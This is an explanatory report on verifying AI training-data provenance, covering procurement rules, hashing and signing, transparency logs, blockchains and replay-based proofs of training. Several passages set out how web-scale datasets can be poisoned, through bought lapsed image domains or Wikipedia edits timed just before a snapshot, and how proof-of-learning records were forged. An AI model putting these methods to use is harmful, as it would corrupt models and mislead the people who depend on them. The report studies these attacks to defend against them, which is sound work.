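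Section 1532 of the act bars AI from DeepSeek and other developers in certain countries, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The Pentagon can enforce this ban only if it knows which model a product contains, which is hard to establish if the model has been renamed. Section 6602 has intelligence agencies document the provenance of data when they track their AI systems, according to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by an advocacy group that campaigned for some of the act's AI provisions.

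*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026), proposed in June by a member of Congress from Oregon, is more demanding. It would bar the Pentagon from signing any contract involving AI unless the contractor first submitted a bill of materials, and would require the contractor to supply an updated one within 48 hours of a request. For each dataset, the bill of materials would state the origin, lineage, country of origin and processing history, and give an "integrity reference", such as a hash.

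The amendment lists the same twelve dataset fields as Friedman and Leiserson's model legislation, in the same order. But Friedman and Leiserson wanted officials only to consider these fields, and advised against fixing particular fields in a statute because the technology changes so quickly. Bynum's amendment would make all twelve compulsory, including the four they thought needed more work. The amendment had no legal force in early December, when the act it would amend, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill.

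### What a supplier commits to

These rules rely on summaries, lists and certificates, which constrain a supplier much less than a cryptographic proof would. Suppose the developer of the helicopter model publishes a summary saying it trained the model on technical manuals from aircraft manufacturers. It could then add 500 manuals, drop 200 and use outdated editions of the rest, and the summary would still be true.

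The developer could sign a certificate stating that it trained the model, identified by its hash, only on the dataset identified by a particular Merkle root. It could not later deny making this claim, and a single contrary file from its servers could show that the claim was false. Friedman and Leiserson think that contract law and laws against false claims to the government can deter dishonest suppliers if the requirements are clear enough. But the certificate would look the same whether it was true or false, so the air force would depend on an audit, a leak or a whistleblower to find out.

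Certificates also depend on a court that can punish the signer. An American buyer would have little recourse if a Chinese lab signed a false one. A cryptographic proof would be equally convincing from either country, because a developer could not feasibly produce a valid proof of a false statement if the mathematics and any hardware it relied on were sound. But the proof would cover only the exact statement proved, so a developer could produce a valid proof about its training data without knowing that the data included a poisoned manual.

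### How the rules compare

None of these laws or recommendations requires a developer to prove that it trained a model on the recorded data, or that it used no other data. At most, they call for the supplier's own statement. US procurement law already requires contractors to certify that they do not use chips from three named Chinese companies. A buyer could write a similar clause about training data, for example requiring a supplier to certify that its model was not trained on the outputs of a competitor's model. That clause would be harder to check, because an inspector can open a device to look for a banned chip but has no comparable way to search a model's weights.

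In the table, "declared" means that the supplier states something without having to prove it.

| Text | Binding? | Integrity | Origin | Use | Completeness | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners, May 2025 | No | Hashes and a signed ledger | Provenance tracking and signatures | Database check before training, without proof | Not covered | Certificate of no known compromised data |
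| NCSC-NZ and partners, March 2026 | No | Hashes and signatures | Declared in a bill of materials | Reproducible builds suggested | Not covered | Filtering and testing |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, May 2026 | No | Dataset hash | Declared | Declared | Not covered | Description only |
| CISA and partners, July 2026 | No | Hashes of software components | Producer of each component declared | Not covered | Full list of software expected, but not checked | Not covered |
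| EU AI Act, public summary | Yes | Not covered | Main sources declared | Declared | Broad summary, without proof | Removal of illegal content described |
| California AB 2013 | Yes | Not covered | Sources or owners declared | Declared | High-level summary, without proof | Cleaning described |
| U.S. Congress, Section 1513 | Yes, for contractors once the Pentagon writes the rules | Left to the framework | Left to the framework | Not covered | Not covered | Framework must address poisoning |
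| Bynum amendment, June 2026 | No, a proposal | Hash or equivalent | Declared | Declared | Declared list, without proof | Description only |

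## Recording data as it is collected and processed

A supplier can fill in a bill of materials accurately only if somebody kept records while collecting the data. For data from an outside source, the advice of the NSA and its partners comes down to seven steps:

1. Fetch the file and note its address and the time.
2. Hash it before any other program alters it.
3. Compare the hash with the one that the dataset's curator published, and discard the file if the two differ.
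4. Sign the hash.
5. Enter the signed hash in an append-only log.
6. Transform the file, for example by cropping an image or extracting the text from a web page.
7. Hash the result and log it as a new entry, with a note of what changed.

NCSC-NZ and its partners would add a quarantine before the data is signed. The developer would keep new data on an isolated system, scan it for malicious content, and move it to the main store only if it passes.

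The signature is the developer's own, so it proves what the developer had but not where the data came from. A secure web connection lets the developer's program check that it has reached the right website, but the website does not sign the page, so a verifier has to trust the address in the log.

Few developers sign what they publish unless they have to. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lets them sign their uploads, but *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 2 per cent of the models there are signed. The main online catalogue of Python software withdrew a similar option because few developers used it and many of the signatures could not be verified.

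### Content that changes after a curator lists it

Comparing hashes matters most for datasets that list web addresses instead of including the content. LAION-400M, for example, pairs the addresses of about 400 million images with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Curators distribute addresses because the images would cost too much to store, or because copyright or privacy concerns stop them from sharing copies. But a website's owner can replace an image at any time, and the website can change owners, so a user may download something the curator never saw.

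Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated the cost of exploiting this by buying lapsed web domains. For less than $60 a year, at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images in any of the ten datasets they studied. For $1,000, the share ranged from about 0.02 to 0.79 per cent.

An attack can succeed by altering an even smaller share of the data. On their own computers, the researchers replaced 1,000 of the images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent, and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel the targeted picture 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also searched for real attacks of this kind and found no sign of any. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

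A curator can publish a hash of each image along with its address, so that users can detect a replaced image by checking its hash. This works only if the curator is honest and gives everyone the same list, and if users check the hashes. Two of the ten datasets already came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

After the researchers warned the curators, six of the datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also wrote an option to check these hashes in img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded. The $60 attack no longer works against anyone who uses this option with those six datasets. But three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (February 2026), from a US intelligence research programme on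 tampered models, still urged organisations to find new ways of protecting data that they download from across the internet.

Uptake may be slow partly because strict checking discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, and in 2023 they downloaded it again. About 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress pictures, which changes the hash. A strict check would have discarded 62 per cent of the available images, though nearly all of those were probably harmless.

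A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would let curators keep more of the images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass a perceptual check. The NSA sheet suggests that curators periodically download their lists again and remove or review whatever has changed. That would keep the hashes current, but curators would have to inspect millions of images more than once.

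In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that one of the lists published by the non-profit LAION included links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2024) also used its stored hashes to find such links. It compared the hashes with 16.2 million supplied by child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. Hashes can therefore support a claim about content only when somebody has already identified the exact file, so this method would not detect a newly written poisoned document.

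LAION's account refers to MD5 hashes of the images, although Carlini and colleagues count its datasets among those with SHA-256 hashes. The difference matters a little because anyone can now produce MD5 collisions. An outsider still can't feasibly make a new image that matches an existing MD5 hash, but whoever supplied the original image could have prepared two images with the same hash in advance.

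### Pages altered just before a snapshot

A Wikipedia download can contain vandalised text even when every user gets exactly the same file. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, publishes regular snapshots of its text, and developers train on these instead of crawling the live pages. Volunteers reverse most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do so keeps the vandalised page permanently. Because the snapshots followed a predictable timetable, an attacker could have timed an edit so that a snapshot captured it before volunteers reversed it.

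Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of public edit records, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could have poisoned up to 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent. They doubted that anyone would reach such rates in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers. But a much lower rate might be enough, since 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia is hundreds of thousands of articles and Souly and colleagues later needed only 250 poisoned documents for their attack.

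Hashing does not help here, because the Foundation would hash the altered page along with everything else.

A delay helps remove bad edits. The researchers proposed that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a while and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. The curator should then hash the corrected version. They estimated that volunteers reverse about 50 per cent of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day. Subtle edits and edits to pages that few people watch would still get through.

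Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, though it cited reliability. It dropped the mid-month snapshot in January 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), so an attacker now has one opportunity a month instead of two. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* directs users to a new export system. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the new system takes its text from a stored table of page content. It is unclear whether this makes a snapshot's contents harder to predict. The engineers have no plans to retire the old system's file of current articles, which one user said several programs depended on.

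Developers can also filter out suspect Wikipedia edits themselves. In May 2024, Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, added a score for the risk that editors will reverse a given version of an article, along with a flag for breaking news, according to its *API Changelog*. A developer could leave out the riskiest versions or impose its own delay. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so a developer that logs which version of each article it downloaded can wait a few days and then drop the versions that editors have since reversed.

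### Crawled pages and agreement between sites

Most pre-training text comes from crawls, in which a program follows links and saves whatever pages it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes very large collections of these pages. A developer can check that its copy of a file matches Common Crawl's, but it cannot check the pages inside because there is no curated original to compare them with. The crawler's copy may be the first that anyone kept.

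A difference between a collected web page and an older copy of it is only weak evidence of tampering, because web pages change for ordinary reasons, sometimes completely.

Carlini and colleagues and the NSA sheet both suggest relying on agreement among websites instead. A developer might accept an image's caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many sites to plant a false caption. This should work reasonably well for things many people post independently, such as pictures of a famous building.

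Checking data by agreement between sites would work badly for a helicopter's bolt settings, which the manufacturer publishes once. If ten other sites have copied the same faulty version, a simple count favours the wrong figure by ten to one. Counting sites helps only if they are independent, which is hard to establish when one person can own dozens of domains and hundreds of newspapers print the same agency story. A strict rule requiring agreement would also discard any page that exists in only one place, including most original writing. Agreement can make some kinds of data harder to poison, but it cannot supply the missing original.

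### Content credentials

A crawled page would have a trusted original if its author had signed it. Content credentials are an attempt to make such signatures routine. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Some camera makers already build them into their cameras.

The signature covers a manifest, a small record attached to the file. According to Balan and colleagues, the manifest contains statements about who made the file, how, when and where, and lists any earlier files that went into it. If those files have manifests too, a verifier can trace the history further back. The manifest also includes a hash of the content, so a verifier can detect if someone attaches the manifest to a different picture. Creators can add a statement about whether they allow AI training on their work.

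The signer is often a device or a software company. A camera signs photographs with its built-in key, and image generators such as Adobe Firefly add manifests that mark their output as synthetic. If someone crops or resizes a photograph, the camera's signature no longer matches it. Editing software can sign the new version, but the verifier then has to trust that software. An attacker who compromised it could forge a signature on any image.

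Zero-knowledge proofs can get round this by showing that an edited image came from a signed original through permitted changes. Balan and colleagues report that an early system took 306 seconds to produce a proof for an image only 128 pixels square. A later system for blanking out parts of ultra-high-definition images takes less than a second.

Reliable figures for how often manifests survive scraping are hard to find. The 2018 image dataset gives some idea of the difficulty, though it predates the C2PA standard. Five years later, 62 per cent of the images still online had changed, and a manifest would no longer have matched any of those unless somebody had signed the new version. Developers' own tools can also remove manifests, since a program that extracts plain text from a web page usually discards whatever is attached to the page. The developer should therefore check the manifest when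 the data arrives and log the result before transforming anything. If a website has already stripped the manifest from a picture, a registry may be able to recover it. DECORAIT, a registry Balan built with a different group of colleagues, looks up manifests using a fingerprint of the image's appearance.

A valid signature does not make the content true, as the NSA sheet also warns. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene or of another photograph. In datasets like LAION-400M, the caption comes from the surrounding web page, which the camera did not sign, so anyone can put a false caption under a genuine picture.

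### One document on its way to the model

Suppose the developer crawls a maintenance bulletin from the helicopter manufacturer's website. The bulletin goes through several more steps before the model is trained on it, and each step needs a new log entry.

| Step | What happens to the bulletin | What the new entry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | A program keeps the words and drops the menus and layout | Hashes from before and after, and the program's version |
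| Deduplication | A program finds eleven other copies on the web and keeps one of the twelve | The address and hash of every copy, and which one it kept |
| Filtering | A classifier scores the text and accepts it, and another program masks a telephone number | The score, the decision, a hash of the classifier and a new hash of the text |
| Tokenisation | A program turns the text into 1,600 tokens and joins them to those of other documents | Hashes of the tokeniser and the token file, and the bulletin's position in the file |
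| Shuffling | A program changes the order of the training data | The random seed and the program's version, or a hash of the final order |

Developers might fail to log deduplication because it leaves the surviving text and its hash unchanged, but without an entry the log can give the wrong source for a text. Many deduplication programs also remove near-duplicates, which are texts that differ by only a few words. Such a program could treat a manufacturer's bulletin and a copycat's version with one altered bolt setting as the same document, and keep the altered one. If the log lists only the manufacturer's address, it then gives the wrong origin for the text that was kept. Deduplication also removes the evidence of how many sites agreed, so a developer that wants to use that agreement as evidence has to count the copies first.

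The log should cover the documents that filters reject as well as those they keep. The Olmo 3 team started with 9.97 billion documents and trained its smaller model on text from 3.87 billion. A verifier checking whether the filters worked as described needs at least the hashes and scores of the rest. Without them, an employee could remove or exempt a document by hand and blame the software. The log should also record each decision, not just the pass mark, because computers round numbers differently and a document near the pass mark may be accepted on one machine and rejected on another.

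Tokenisation is simple to repeat, because the same tokeniser always turns the same text into the same numbers. Verification becomes harder when the training program joins the documents and cuts them into blocks of equal length. If each block holds 8,192 tokens and the bulletin starts at token 7,501, its first 692 tokens fall in one block and the other 908 in the next, so no block's hash will match the bulletin's. To find the bulletin, a verifier needs an index of where each document starts, and to rebuild the two blocks, it also needs the neighbouring documents.

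Some changes are never saved to a file. For example, a training program may crop each image at random just before passing it to the model. The NSA sheet recommends new entries only for lasting changes. A developer can account for temporary changes by logging the code and the random seed, which a verifier can use to reproduce the crops.

A separate entry for every document would make the log unwieldy. At 200 bytes per entry, 9.97 billion documents would add about 2 terabytes at each step. The developer can instead log documents in large batches, recording one Merkle root for each batch's input and another for its output.

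In practice, the chain usually breaks between the saved page and the finished training set. Balan and colleagues call this the first gap in verifying how developers build AI systems, and divide it into choosing the data and converting it into a form that the training program can read. Most research on proofs of training starts with the finished training set and does not verify the earlier steps. Balan and colleagues knew of only one scheme that proved the correctness of two standard numerical transformations, and ordinary text pipelines use neither. Another scheme covered basic operations on tables, such as filtering and sorting, but not converting the data for a particular model.

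Ordinary data handling probably causes many breaks in the record too. A developer may delete the raw pages to save space, or start with a dataset that someone else has already cleaned. The record then starts with the oldest surviving file, and nobody can confirm what came before it.

If the developer has kept everything, a verifier can choose a few thousand documents at random and repeat the text extraction, filtering and tokenisation for each, which takes very little computation compared with training. This would expose careless record-keeping but would probably miss a single altered document. Deduplication is harder to check this way, because whether the program keeps a document depends on all the others in the collection.

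## Where to keep the record: signed databases, public logs and blockchains

A developer that has recorded every step from web page to training file could still change the record later. How easily it could do so depends on whether it keeps the record in its own signed database, in a public log that outsiders watch, or on a public blockchain, which is a shared database that many separately run computers maintain.

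| | Signed internal database | Public log with witnesses | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could rewrite it | The developer, or a thief with its key | The log's operator, with help from enough witnesses | A group that controlled most of the network |
| Who would notice | Nobody outside, unless someone holds an earlier hash | Honest witnesses | Anyone who keeps a copy of the chain |
| What it costs | Storage and staff time | Little per entry, but someone has to run and monitor the log | A fee for each entry |
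| What outsiders see | Nothing | A hash, the signer's identity and the time | A root, an account address, the time and any labels |

### A database that the developer signs

The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only database, which protects the record from an employee who can edit files but lacks the signing key. The company can still rewrite the whole log undetected unless an outsider holds a recent hash of it.

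The developer could send a customer the latest hash every day. At 32 bytes per hash, this would take only 11,680 bytes a year. Other customers would have to trust that customer or collect hashes themselves.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A customer downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and a program checks that they match. These steps do not involve a public log, so a thief with NVIDIA's key could sign a different version for one customer without the others finding out.

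NVIDIA doesn't sign a model until just before publishing it, although it promotes model signing as trust "from development to deployment". One of the signed models is a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but it is not evidence of what data Meta used.

### A log that outsiders watch

A transparency log is an append-only log that anyone can read. Its entries form a Merkle tree, and the operator regularly signs the root. As the log grows, the operator provides consistency proofs, short lists of hashes that show the new tree contains all of the old one, unchanged.

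Sigstore, a free service for signing software, uses such a log, called Rekor. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted it to AI models. Signing a model takes four steps:

1. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or Microsoft.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the account, typically for ten minutes.
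3. The program signs the model's hash and sends the signature and certificate to the log.
4. The log returns a membership proof, which the developer publishes with the model. The developer no longer needs the private key.

Nearly all the computing time goes to hashing. A machine with 128 virtual processors took 32 minutes to hash and sign the files of Llama 3.1 405B, which total about 2.3 terabytes, and signing took less than a second of that. The same machine hashed a 1-terabyte file in 800 seconds. At that rate, hashing the 23.7 terabytes of tokens for the smaller Olmo 3 model would take a little over five hours.

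Google (2025), which helped release the first stable version of this software, listed signing datasets as a future goal. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes that developers enter the hashes of their datasets in a transparency log before training, so nobody can alter the record afterwards.

The operator could still cheat by keeping two versions of the log, showing one to a customer and the other to the people who look for false entries. Public logging prevents these split views only if somebody compares the versions, although Google wrote that it makes them impossible. A witness, which is an outside party, does this by remembering the last root it saw and signing a new one only after checking the consistency proof. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* stresses that witnesses do not check whether the entries are legitimate.

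Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that a redesigned log was ready for general use and listed built-in witnessing as coming "soon". According to Transparency.dev, an earlier network of witnesses had already included Sigstore among the logs it watched. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* now describes witnessing as part of the new log.

Somebody also has to read the entries and recognise the false ones. Logs are useless without such monitoring, according to *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda's guide to adding a log to a public directory of encryption keys. For a training record, the developer is best placed to spot an entry it never made. But it has no reason to report its own false entries, so a regulator or customer would need to monitor the log too.

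### A root on a blockchain

*Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) presents a prototype that puts very little on the blockchain and keeps the data file elsewhere. The owner's browser builds a Merkle tree over a table of data, with one leaf for each cell, and computes the root. The owner then signs a transaction that sends the 32-byte root to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract stores the root with the time, the owner's address, the file's name and type, and a label for the hashing method.

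If the root of a received file differs from the stored one, a verifier who can obtain an authentic copy can compare the two trees to find which cells changed. This is useful when a developer has already trained a model on the altered file, because two changed labels may require only minor retraining, while thousands call for a full investigation. However, if a row has been inserted, the comparison marks nearly every later row as changed.

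Ali and Cassioli ran the system only on a test network, with files under 2 megabytes, and have not measured the fees on a live network. They also leave dishonest owners to future work, but a verifier of training data has to consider that the owner may be lying. The scheme can also reveal more than it needs to. File names may be informative, and the leaves contain no secret random number, so anyone who saw the hash of a short cell, such as a person's age, could find the value by trying every possibility.

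Other projects keep similar records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two fields meet, describes Everlyn, a video generator that records a hash of each video it makes, and Numbers Protocol and Starling Lab, which log content credentials. These records contain only dated claims, so they cannot by themselves distinguish human work from AI output or make AI models trustworthy, although promoters often say they can.

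Allen and colleagues found that in existing systems the training datasets and model checkpoints appear to stay off the blockchain, often where users cannot reach them, so those users have a root but nothing to check against it. The survey is more convincing because several of its authors work for blockchain companies and would gain if the bolder claims were true.

A blockchain adds a date that no single party can alter, and it lets parties who distrust one another share a record that none of them controls. But the date shows only that the root existed by then, so a developer could register a dataset in March for a model it finished in January.

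The blockchain also cannot ensure that entries are true or reveal data that the developer left out of the record. If the developer registers a false claim, the network preserves it along with the correct ones. Showing that a model was trained on the registered data requires replay, a zero-knowledge proof or trusted hardware.

Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their commitment scheme, which can prove that a document is absent from a committed dataset but not that the developer trained the model on that dataset. Each document has only one possible position in the scheme's tree, and the developer proves that this position is empty without revealing the other documents. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds. At that rate, the smaller Olmo 3 model's 3.87 billion documents would take about an hour, although memory limited the test to 100 million entries.

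### Ten roots for one model

Suppose the developer of the helicopter model publishes roots for ten datasets in March and trains on one that contains a competitor's stolen manuals. In June a court asks what data it used, and the developer opens the root of a dataset without the manuals. The hash matches and the date is genuine. Publishing the roots fixed the contents of all ten datasets, but it did not commit the developer to training on a particular one.

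If ten sources might cause trouble, the developer could record a root for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to include or omit them. The roots would take up only 32 kilobytes. Whichever of these sources the court objected to, the developer would have a root from March for a dataset without it. The roots look like random numbers, so nobody else could tell what the other datasets contained.

A verifier can make this much harder with four rules:

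- **One account.** The verifier accepts roots only from an account that the developer named in advance. Ali and Cassioli need this rule because anyone can register any root with their contract. The contract also lists every root from a given account, so the verifier would see all ten.
- **One root per training run.** The developer registers a run number, the dataset's root and the hash of the starting weights before training. The verifier ignores any later root for the same run. *OVIG* goes further and also has the training rules and the number of steps published before training starts.
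- **No unexplained roots.** An auditor can ask the developer to open every root in private, and a root that it cannot open counts against it.
- **One run per model.** The developer registers the hash of the finished weights with the number of the run that produced them.

The developer could still register ten runs and attribute the model to the most convenient one. Registering that many would not look unusual, because large developers run many experiments. The developer could also train on an eleventh dataset that it never registered. The verifier therefore still needs proof that the named run's data produced the weights, but the rules at least leave only one dataset to test.

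The verifier also needs a complete list of the developer's entries, because a membership proof shows only that a particular entry is in the log. Valsorda explains that a monitor currently has to download the whole log to find all of a developer's entries, and expected an index that removes this need to be ready before the end of 2026. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) describes a log with efficient search built in, designed for messaging users' keys. A similar log of training runs would make a second root easy to find.

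### Deleting personal data

European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, to have their personal data erased, which conflicts with keeping a record that nobody can delete from. The NSA sheet recommends an append-only database only "where feasible", since an organisation may need to delete older material.

The developer can avoid most of the conflict by keeping personal data out of the permanent record. It adds a secret random number to each document before hashing it, stores the documents and numbers privately, and publishes only the root. If someone requests erasure, the developer deletes the document and its random number but keeps the hash. The proofs for all the other documents still work, and nobody can test whether the hash came from a particular text.

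Without the random number, anyone could recover a phone number from its hash by guessing, so a regulator might reasonably treat the hash as personal data. Valsorda solves the same problem for email addresses with a hash that only the operator can compute. When a user leaves the directory, the operator stops providing the value that links the address to its log entries.

Erasing a document makes the record harder to check, because a verifier can no longer read the document or repeat the training exactly. Publishing the dataset would create a worse problem. Ali and Cassioli let owners put files on IPFS, a public file-sharing network, but an owner cannot make other people delete their copies.

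### Stolen keys and old signatures

Anyone who steals the developer's key can sign false entries in the developer's name. Sigstore reduces this risk by using each key only once, but an attacker can break into the developer's account instead. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let attackers upload models under other people's names.

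The security company Trail of Bits warns in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) that someone with a stolen identity can sign a malicious entry and have it logged like any other. The company has improved a program that notifies identity owners of new entries under their names. An owner who uses it can discover the theft, though perhaps only after somebody has relied on the malicious entry.

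A blockchain account usually keeps the same key for much longer. Ali and Cassioli assume that nobody steals it, and leave the problem of replacing or cancelling keys to future work. Their contract has no administrator who could block a thief. In both systems, a thief can add false entries but cannot alter the genuine ones already there.

Signatures also weaken with age, even if nobody steals the key. An RSA signature is secure only while nobody can factor a large number in the public key. In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number published as a factoring challenge. The US standards agency NIST no longer allows 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures.

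Most RSA keys now in use have at least 2,048 bits, far more than any RSA number publicly factored. But a court or a defence ministry may need to check a 2026 training record in 2046. By then, an attacker who had broken the key used to sign the record could sign a false one and date it 2026.

Longer RSA keys would take ordinary computers longer to factor but would give little protection against a large quantum computer, which could also break the elliptic-curve signatures that Sigstore uses by default. This is why the NSA sheet recommends quantum-resistant signatures from the start. A developer can re-sign the roots of older records with a quantum-resistant key, and the NSA's December warning about existing systems is a good reason to do so now.

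A public log or blockchain can help even after a signature becomes forgeable, because the record's hashes show which entries existed before then. Someone has to preserve the old entries, though. Sigstore periodically starts a new log and freezes the previous one, and it tells developers to keep each membership proof with the file it covers. The developer should also leave a copy of the log's root with an outsider, because the operator's signature on the root will also become less secure over time.

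### Whether the record needs a blockchain

The case for a blockchain is strongest when the parties are rivals. If an American regulator and a Chinese lab needed a shared record of the lab's training data, neither would want to rely on a log run by the other side. A public blockchain already exists and accepts entries from anyone who pays the fee, and no operator can refuse an entry or close the service. Ali and Cassioli give a similar reason for choosing one. A smart contract could also automatically reject a second root for the same run, though Ali and Cassioli's contract does not.

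Blockchains vary in reliability. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while other chains have failed repeatedly.

The case for a plain log is that a training record needs much less than a payment system. A cryptocurrency's computers have to agree on every transaction so that nobody can spend the same coin twice. A training record needs only a fixed order and outsiders who would notice a change. Valsorda added a log with witnesses to the key directory in fewer than 500 lines of code. The witnesses are cheap enough to run as a free public service because each stores only the latest root of a log. Their signatures include the time, so several parties vouch for the date.

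This works only if the witnesses are independent enough. The key directory accepts a root signed by any two of its three witnesses, and Valsorda's own company runs both the log and one of the witnesses. In principle, the company could sign two conflicting versions and send one to each of the other witnesses, and neither would detect the conflict.

Ten witnesses would be enough for the American regulator and the Chinese lab, with three from the United States, three from China and four from other countries. Each root would need seven signatures, so any two accepted versions would share at least 7 + 7 − 10 = 4 witnesses, one more than either country has. Two conflicting versions could therefore be accepted only if at least one honest witness signed both, which it would refuse to do. If one country's three witnesses stopped signing, the other seven could continue. The arrangement fails if either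 country also controls one of the four neutral witnesses.

A plain log can do the same job as a blockchain, but rival states would first have to find witnesses that both of them trust. No such group of witnesses exists yet for training records. Transparency.dev reports that custodians have installed 15 dedicated witness devices, but a single team at Google, TrustFabric, backs the whole network. Until rival states find witnesses they both trust, a developer can keep its entries in a plain log and publish the log's root on a blockchain once a day, which gives every entry an independent date for a single daily fee.

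## Checking by replay that a model was trained on the recorded data

The most direct way to check that a developer trained a model on its registered dataset is to repeat the training, but a verifier can rarely afford to repeat all of it. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did so for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers put together. It can afford to repeat a sample:

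1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. It commits to the checkpoints and to the data it used between them.
2. The verifier picks some of the intervals at random.
3. For each one, the developer hands over the checkpoints at the start and end, and the data in between.
4. The verifier checks these against the commitment, loads the first checkpoint, trains it on the data and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

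The verifier must choose the intervals after the developer has committed, because a developer that knew them in advance could cheat in the others. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a proposal from Germany's federal information security agency, set out this procedure in 2020.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what a checkpoint must hold besides the weights for training to resume, including the state of the random number generator, the position in the data and the optimiser state. The optimiser state consists mainly of two running averages for each weight, which the training program uses to calculate how much to change that weight. At four bytes per number, the weights and averages of a 7-billion-weight model take up 84 gigabytes. Saving them every 1,000 steps of the smaller Olmo 3 run would take about 118 terabytes, five times as much as the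 training tokens.

### Why two runs never quite match

A verifier who follows this procedure faithfully will usually end up with slightly different weights, because computers round almost every result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

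Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split long sums among thousands of threads that run at once. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that many groups of threads contribute to each gradient, which determines how to adjust the model's weights, and that the order in which the groups finish determines the gradient's last digits. That order can change between runs on the same chip.

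Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that using a different chip adds further differences. Some programs multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others use two operations and round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on different makes of chip.

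These errors are tiny at first but accumulate. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) retrained an image classifier from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order. After one step, the error was 0.1 per cent of the distance between two independently trained models, and after the full 78,000 steps it was about 95 per cent. A verifier therefore learns almost nothing from repeating a whole run, even when the developer is honest, unless the developer has taken special care to make the run repeatable. The verifier has to restart periodically from the developer's checkpoints and accept small differences.

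### Proof of learning and the forgeries that broke it

Jia and colleagues used this idea in a method they called proof of learning, which was meant to help the owner of a stolen model show that they had trained it. The owner keeps periodic checkpoints, the training settings, a list of the data in each batch and hashes of that data. The verifier replays the intervals in which the weights changed most and accepts any result within a set tolerance.

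Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest moves because a forger who joined two unrelated runs would leave an unusually large jump between them. They also required proof of where the run began. If the owner started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. If the owner claims a random start, the verifier tests whether the first weights look random. For their smaller image classifier, the test detected that the weights were no longer random after an average of seven training steps.

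In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team of the method's seven inventors and one new member, forged records that passed the check and took less computing than honest training. They traced the weakness mainly to the tolerance. Nobody understood the noise in training well enough to set a limit that accepted every honest step and rejected every false one, so a forger could keep false steps within the tolerance. Replaying only the largest updates weakened the check further, because a forger could control which updates were largest. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how training works, though they thought commitments to the data were a promising direction.

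### Tying the data order to the data

Proof of learning only has to defeat forgers who use less computing than the original run. That standard is reasonable for theft, since a thief who has to repeat the training gains nothing. It is too weak for a regulator or a rival state, because a developer that wants to hide its data may be willing to use far more computing.

Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard in their definition of a proof of training data. Let D* be the data that the developer really used and W* the finished weights. The developer gives the verifier a dataset, the training settings and supporting evidence, such as checkpoints. The procedure is valid if it meets two conditions:

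- When the developer reports D* honestly, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- When the developer reports any other dataset D, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever feasible computation the developer used to prepare the lie.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. Choi and colleagues offer practical tests that defeat the forgeries known at the time, but they do not claim to meet this definition. They hope others will attack and improve the tests.

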